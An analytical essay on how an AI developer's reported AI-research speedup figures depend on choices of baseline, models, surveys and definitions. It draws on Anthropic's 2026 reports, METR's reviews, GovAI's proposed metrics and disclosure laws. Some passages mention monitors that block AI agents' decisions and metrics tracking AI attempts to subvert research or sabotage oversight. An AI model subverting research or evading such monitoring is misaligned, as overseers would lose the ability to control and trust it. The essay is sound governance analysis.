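A developer could lower the figure most by reporting progress instead of coding speed, which takes the laboratory from 5x to 1.56x. Counting the progress that comes from larger training runs would lower it further. If those runs supply a third of all progress and AI doesn't speed them up, the figure is 1.37x. A developer could choose this measure in good faith, because safety thresholds concern how quickly dangerous abilities arrive, and coding speed is a poor measure of that.

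A recent baseline lowers the reported figure because it leaves out the speedup AI was already providing. AI made the laboratory's research 1.3 times as fast last year and its overall progress 1.2 times as fast, so this year's 1.37x is only 1.14x when compared with last year. A developer whose pace rises by 10% every quarter doubles its pace in less than two years, but never reports more than 1.1x if it always compares with the previous quarter. The developer may still have a practical reason to use a recent baseline, since recent records are usually more complete and old benchmarks often can't distinguish between new models.

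A developer can lower a rate ratio by moving the breakpoint later, so that the baseline includes some of the faster period. For example, a company's models might have gained 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and 19 a year since. If the company extends the baseline to April 2026, the six fast months raise the baseline average to about 12.2 points a year, and the ratio falls from 1.9x to 1.6x. Using the fastest stretch of the past as the baseline also lowers the ratio. Anthropic's policy does this, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A good reason to do so is that the rest of the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

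A developer can also count only the part of the speedup that it can prove AI caused. With METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, 1.9x becomes 1.72x. If the developer accepts the evidence for only half of the acceleration, it reports 1.45x. If it insists on experimental proof, it reports 1x, because nobody has experimentally compared a whole laboratory with and without AI. The required standard of proof can therefore matter more than any measurement. Anthropic's policy sets a fairly low standard, since AI's role only has to be plausible. Separating AI's share in some way makes sense, because better AI can speed up research further, whereas a round of hiring doesn't lead to the next one.

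A developer could report a lower figure by requiring a speedup to last, since this averages the fast months with slower ones. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates how long a task Claude Mythos Preview could complete with 80% reliability, and concludes that the model might represent six months of progress in two, or three times the usual pace. If the other ten months of the year were ordinary, the year would contain sixteen months of progress, for an annual figure of 1.33x. Todd also gives a good reason to wait, since one model may be a fluke and should hardly change the best guess of the trend. But a laboratory that waits for a full year at double speed will have made two years of progress before it reports anything.

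### Choosing the models and the people

Including unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration shows up only in counts that include internal models, so a developer that counted only public ones could report 1x. A report's cut-off date can also exclude new models. According to METR, Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, so the next report would be the first to cover models that finished training later. A company may leave out its newest models because it hasn't finished testing them, or because it doesn't want competitors to know how good they are.

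A developer can lower the figure from a survey by including staff who barely use AI. Suppose a fifth of a company's employees use its best model and become 12 times as productive, while everyone else becomes 1.5 times as productive. The mean for the whole company is 3.6x and the median is 1.5x. If the heavy users also do most of the research that improves the models, both figures are misleading. But surveying only heavy users would select the people AI helps most and probably some of its greatest enthusiasts. Results by team would avoid both problems, and Anthropic already has them. The list of data METR received, which thezvi reproduces, includes surveys of self-reported uplift by team, code output for some research teams and records attributing progress to specific staff.

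### Choosing how to word the answer

Broad answer categories can hide large differences. In Anthropic's 16-person survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest option covered every probability below 50%. A published multiplier of "below 2x" is just as vague, because it could mean 1.97x or 1.05x. At 1.97x, a laboratory makes almost 24 months of progress in a year, and at 1.05x it makes less than 13. Broad categories are still useful because most people can't meaningfully distinguish a 3% chance from a 6% chance.

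Turning a graded measure into a yes-or-no test loses even more information. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research in August and did none of it fully autonomously. A company that reported only whether AI could work fully autonomously would answer no, and would still do so if AI led 95% of the work. However, a safety policy needs a threshold, because at some point the company has to decide whether to introduce stronger safeguards.

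Finally, the developer can change the definition between reports. Suppose the invented laboratory publishes 1.56x this year, comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. Next year the speedup by that measure is 2x, but the laboratory now compares itself with the year before and publishes 1.28x. Readers would think the speedup had shrunk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Such changes may well be improvements. METR had criticised the February report for overlooking acceleration before full automation, and a company must be able to change its test to respond to such criticism.

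A developer can combine several of these choices. Compared with last year, when the laboratory already had some AI help, its overall progress is 1.14 times as fast. If it credits AI with only half of that increase, the figure falls to 1.07x. The laboratory could then truthfully announce that AI had demonstrably added 7% to its pace of progress since last year, even though its coding is five times as fast.

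| Choice | Effect in the examples | Disclosure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Report progress instead of coding speed | 5x becomes 1.37x | Both figures and the formula connecting them |
| Use a recent baseline | 1.37x becomes 1.14x | The pace in each earlier period, and an estimate of the pace without AI |
| Count only proven effects of AI | 1.9x becomes anything from 1x to 1.72x | The total acceleration, AI's estimated share and the standard of proof |
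| Require the speedup to last | 3x becomes 1.33x | The score and date of every model |
| Leave out unreleased models | 1.9x becomes 1.7x | How many models the company left out, and the result with them |
| Average over people who barely use AI | 12x becomes 3.6x or 1.5x | Results by team and by amount of AI use |
| Offer coarse survey answers | 1% and 49% look the same | The questionnaire and the number of people who chose each answer |
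| Use a yes-or-no test | 26% becomes "no" | The full distribution of grades |
| Change the definition | 2x becomes 1.28x | Both definitions applied to both years |

### Why a developer might want a low figure

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem. A company's reported profit depends partly on judgements, such as how quickly its machines lose value, so managers can raise or lower it without breaking the rules. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978) that large profits attract regulators, taxes and public hostility, which gives companies under political scrutiny a reason to choose accounting methods that lower their reported profit. This argument later became known as the political cost hypothesis.

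Watts and Zimmerman examined American companies' submissions to the accounting standards body on a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Among companies whose reported earnings would have fallen under the proposal, the larger ones, which presumably attract more political attention, were more likely to support it. This is evidence of which rules companies wanted, but it doesn't show how they used the discretion that existing rules allowed.

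Jennifer Jones studied that freedom in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (1991). She looked at 23 companies in five American industries that were seeking protection from foreign competition. A federal commission was investigating whether imports had injured these industries, so the companies had a reason to look unprofitable. Accruals are the accounting entries that make a company's reported profit differ from its cash flow. Jones used each company's earlier years to predict its normal accruals from its change in sales and its property and equipment. In the year the commission completed its investigation, actual accruals lowered profits by more than she had predicted.

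These companies may have been in unusual trouble, which could also have produced unusual accruals. Still, because the study estimates what companies would normally report and checks whether they deviate from it when they have something to gain, it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a motive.

A high speedup figure may also bring an AI developer expenses and political pressure. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken several steps by the time it reaches its threshold, including making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Those steps presumably take money and staff time. A high figure can also attract politicians' attention. After METR published its findings, thezvi endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Chan and colleagues note that results showing AI outperforming people at research could make the public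 worry about unemployment or a loss of control.

To repeat Jones's study for AI, researchers would need to estimate the speedup they would normally expect from a company's code output, staff numbers and computing power. They could then check whether reported speedups fall below that estimate when a safety decision depends on them. There are currently far too few developers, and too few reports from each, to tell such a pattern from chance.

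### Why it might want a high figure

Investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, and skilled researchers may prefer to work there. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results voluntarily for marketing and recruiting, but warn that companies may omit weak ones. Anthropic had another reason to report strong results in autumn 2026, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

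High figures can also support a political argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the June publication containing the 80% figure also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Such a call is more persuasive if AI is already speeding up its own development. A company that wanted the whole industry regulated could therefore prefer a high figure, even if the regulation would hurt its own business.

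An AI developer can publish a high speedup figure for coding and a low one for progress on the same day, and both can be correct. Investors may remember the first and regulators the second. A manufacturer can't do this with its profit, because it reports one figure to everyone and has to decide whether a high or a low one suits it better.

### Anthropic's choices

Anthropic's high figures mostly measure coding and productivity, and its low ones progress and replacement. This pattern is not evidence that Anthropic chose each measure to suit its audience, because coding would have sped up more than progress at a completely candid company too, as the invented laboratory illustrates. Each of the low figures also has a possible innocent explanation.

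| Low figure in 2026 | Possible innocent explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| February: nobody in the survey believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold | People who gave higher answers had misunderstood the question | Similar misunderstandings among those whom the company didn't contact |
| April: below 2x, despite 4x productivity | Staff overestimated their gains, and experiments still need chips | An internal calculation with a much higher result |
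| August: below 2x in the public report | The company's central estimate was just under two | Drafts that discuss how a higher figure would look |
| August: no research at AL5 | No work met the definition | An earlier definition that some work would have met |
| September: no sustained doubling attributable to AI | The policy's own conditions led to this wording | A looser reading of those conditions in other documents |
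| Early November: 1.7x | The newest models were not ready for inclusion | A finished estimate that already included them |

Almost everything in the right-hand column would be in drafts, messages and unpublished calculations, which outsiders rarely see. The August report comes closest to a direct test, because Anthropic described the same quantity to two audiences in the same month. The public version was more reassuring, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. This is some evidence that the company leaned towards the low side in public, but not that it meant to mislead. Its central estimate really was below two, and Anthropic gave METR the private version that made the comparison possible.

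Some of Anthropic's other reporting choices don't fit an attempt to make its speedup look small. The April system card gave both the 4x survey result and the conclusion of less than 2x, so critics could question how one was converted into the other. Anthropic's March poll covered research staff rather than the whole company, and its 8x figure compares with a period before AI agents wrote much code. Both choices favour higher figures. In September, Anthropic published the whole distribution of automation grades, when it could have reported only that nothing was fully autonomous.

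Anthropic also invited METR to measure the speedup. Sam McCandlish says in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company that wanted to hide a speedup would be unlikely to arrange for outsiders to measure it just when it expected the speedup to grow. METR also criticised the August report and warned about the risks of faster progress, so publicity seems an unlikely motive for the invitation, even though an independent finding of 1.9x could be good publicity shortly before a share sale.

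The redactions don't settle the question either. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but it let METR publish the 1.9x, which depends on scores for unreleased models and which a company that wanted the lowest figure would have removed. But it also removed much of the evidence that had persuaded METR, which a company that wanted the highest figure would have left in, and, as ETV Bharat reports, limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Anthropic's stated reason, protecting information that could help rivals, explains the redactions at least as well as a wish for a low or high figure does.

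Anthropic's share-sale filing is also ambiguous. In early November the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, as Cotra notes. In the amended version of 10 November, according to Zinner, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Companies selling shares must disclose serious risks and can be sued for leaving out an important one, so both statements could be legal caution, an attempt to attract investors, or a mixture of the two. Overall, the record doesn't fit a consistent preference for high or low figures, but it is too small to rule out a motive behind particular choices.

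### Fixing the definition in advance

A developer has much less room to choose a convenient figure if it has to publish its method before it knows the result. It would have to specify the baseline period, which models and staff to include, how to average, how strong the evidence must be to credit AI, and how many months "sustained" means. If Anthropic's policy defined "sustained" as six months, for example, outsiders could at least work out when a doubling would count.

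But fixed definitions go out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so a comparison based on those tests would show no further improvement. A company that has to change its method can apply the old and new versions to the same period. If the old version gives 1.8x and the new one gives 1.5x, readers know that the change of method lowered the figure by 0.3.

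A known definition can also be easier to game. METR dates each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If this became a rule with consequences, a company could delay the date by giving a powerful model to only 49% of its staff. An evaluator with access to the company could notice this and, if not bound to a fixed formula, use a more sensible date.

If developers published ranges, their choice of a single number would matter less. A regulator who reads "Our best estimate is 1.9x, and it could be between 1.3x and 3x" learns that the pace may have doubled, which they wouldn't learn from "below 2x".

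### What GovAI proposes to measure

Chan and colleagues, several of them from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. None of the metrics is a research progress multiplier, but several would provide missing inputs for converting between productivity and progress.

| GovAI metric | What the company would record | How it would help |
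|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Hours spent on each research activity | Shows how much of the job is coding and how this changes |
| Staff survey | Self-reported gains by kind of task | Allows comparisons between teams |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Tracks progress in algorithms directly |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Shows how much hiring could have contributed |
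| Compute distribution | Computing power used for each activity | Shows whether more of it goes to running AI internally |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Can inform the exponent on labour |

Capital share may be the most useful of these metrics for checking a conversion. In the economic model that links the labour exponent to spending, a laboratory that spends 60% of its research budget on computing has a labour exponent of 0.4, so a fourfold researcher uplift would make research about 1.7 times as fast. With a capital share of 80%, the same uplift would make research only 1.3 times as fast. Chan and colleagues consider capital share relatively straightforward to report, though they propose it for a different purpose, as a possible sign that machines are replacing labour.

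Time records are harder to collect because they require tracking software and raise privacy concerns. They also don't cover work done before the tracking began, so a company that installs the software now would learn how much time its researchers spend coding with AI but would still have to estimate how much they spent coding without it.

The other eight metrics mostly concern abilities and oversight. Companies would test how well AI does research tasks on its own, and compare it with people and with teams of people and AI. They would also test whether their oversight systems catch sabotage, and whether models behave in ways nobody intended. In daily use, they would record how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it may do without approval, how often its work contains defects and how often it tries to subvert the research. These metrics can matter even if the speedup is small,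 because AI that makes important decisions badly is still a risk.

Publishing several metrics together makes it harder for a developer to understate the speedup. Suppose a company reports that AI makes its research 1.1 times as fast. With a labour exponent of 0.55, this implies that researchers have become only 1.19 times as productive. If its records also show five times as much code, and coding still takes half of researchers' time, we would expect them to be about 2.24 times as productive. The company might have a good explanation, such as much of the code being worthless, but readers would know to ask about the discrepancy.

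Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, compute distribution and capital share. Governments might then publish only industry totals or averages. This would protect individual companies but could hide the one that matters most. If three equally large developers had capital shares of 50%, 55% and 90%, the published average would be 65%, and the public would not know that one of them was spending very little on people.

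### Measures that other laboratories could copy

According to Business Today, Anthropic argues that other AI companies could regularly publish measurements comparable to its own, which would make changes visible over time. Besides the automation grades, Anthropic published figures on AI agents and computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. That month, a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000.

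Anthropic also reported that, during one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself was driving. Anthropic calls both figures conservative. Chan and colleagues want this kind of data on compute distribution, although a company could easily choose an unusually good week. Publishing every quarter, with the dates announced beforehand, would make that harder.

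None of these figures is a speedup, and companies have no standard way to produce them. A company that counts each call to a model as a decision could report ten times as many decisions as one that counts whole tasks, and a much lower share of blocked decisions. Companies would have to agree on units before their figures could be compared, and the figures would still be self-reported.

### Outside access and commercial secrets

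METR reviewed Anthropic's work on these risks three times in 2026, under different terms. Anthropic could veto the review of its February risk report, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic could veto this review too, and it redacted nothing in either one.

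METR had much deeper access for its autumn assessment, and Anthropic redacted much more. This is unsurprising, since an evaluator who sees only a company's report has few secrets to reveal. Such an evaluator also has little chance of finding out what the company left out, so a review with no redactions can be less informative than one with many. An evaluator can partly make up for redactions by describing what is missing, as METR did with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

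Anthropic's objection that disclosure could help rivals go faster applies to few of the disclosures that would expose a low figure. Most of these disclosures concern how the company calculated the number rather than how it achieved the speedup. Compute distribution is a borderline case, since it could reveal a company's research priorities but not its methods. The main exception is the evidence for AI's share of an acceleration. An evaluator with access to that evidence and no commercial interest is probably the best available solution, although the public has to trust its judgement.

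Announcing that AI has doubled a laboratory's pace may also lead competitors to put more money into automating their own research, even if the announcement reveals no method. Publishing the same figure might also persuade governments to act sooner, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. These effects matter to whether a developer should publish the speedup at all, but they don't justify publishing a misleadingly low figure.

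### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all deal with disclosure by developers of advanced AI. None appears to define a measure of research speedup, so a company can comply with all three without publishing any of the figures discussed here.

Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* described the Californian bill in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The bill required large developers to publish safety policies and reports on their models, and strengthened whistleblower protections. Legislators had just removed a requirement for outside audits. Opponents complained that the remaining duties would still force companies to reveal trade secrets.

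The final law lets each large developer write its own safety framework but prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following that framework. The developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. If the framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress, a misleading claim to be below it could break the law, even though the law contains no such threshold. A developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

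New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's. The European code is voluntary and asks signatories to set their own measurable risk levels. Under all three, a developer still has considerable freedom to choose a definition that gives a low figure, as long as it applies the definition honestly.

Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator can't easily recognise a misleading figure without the data behind it. Transformer expected that catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. For speedup figures, that insider would have to know which other results the company had calculated and why it chose the one it published.
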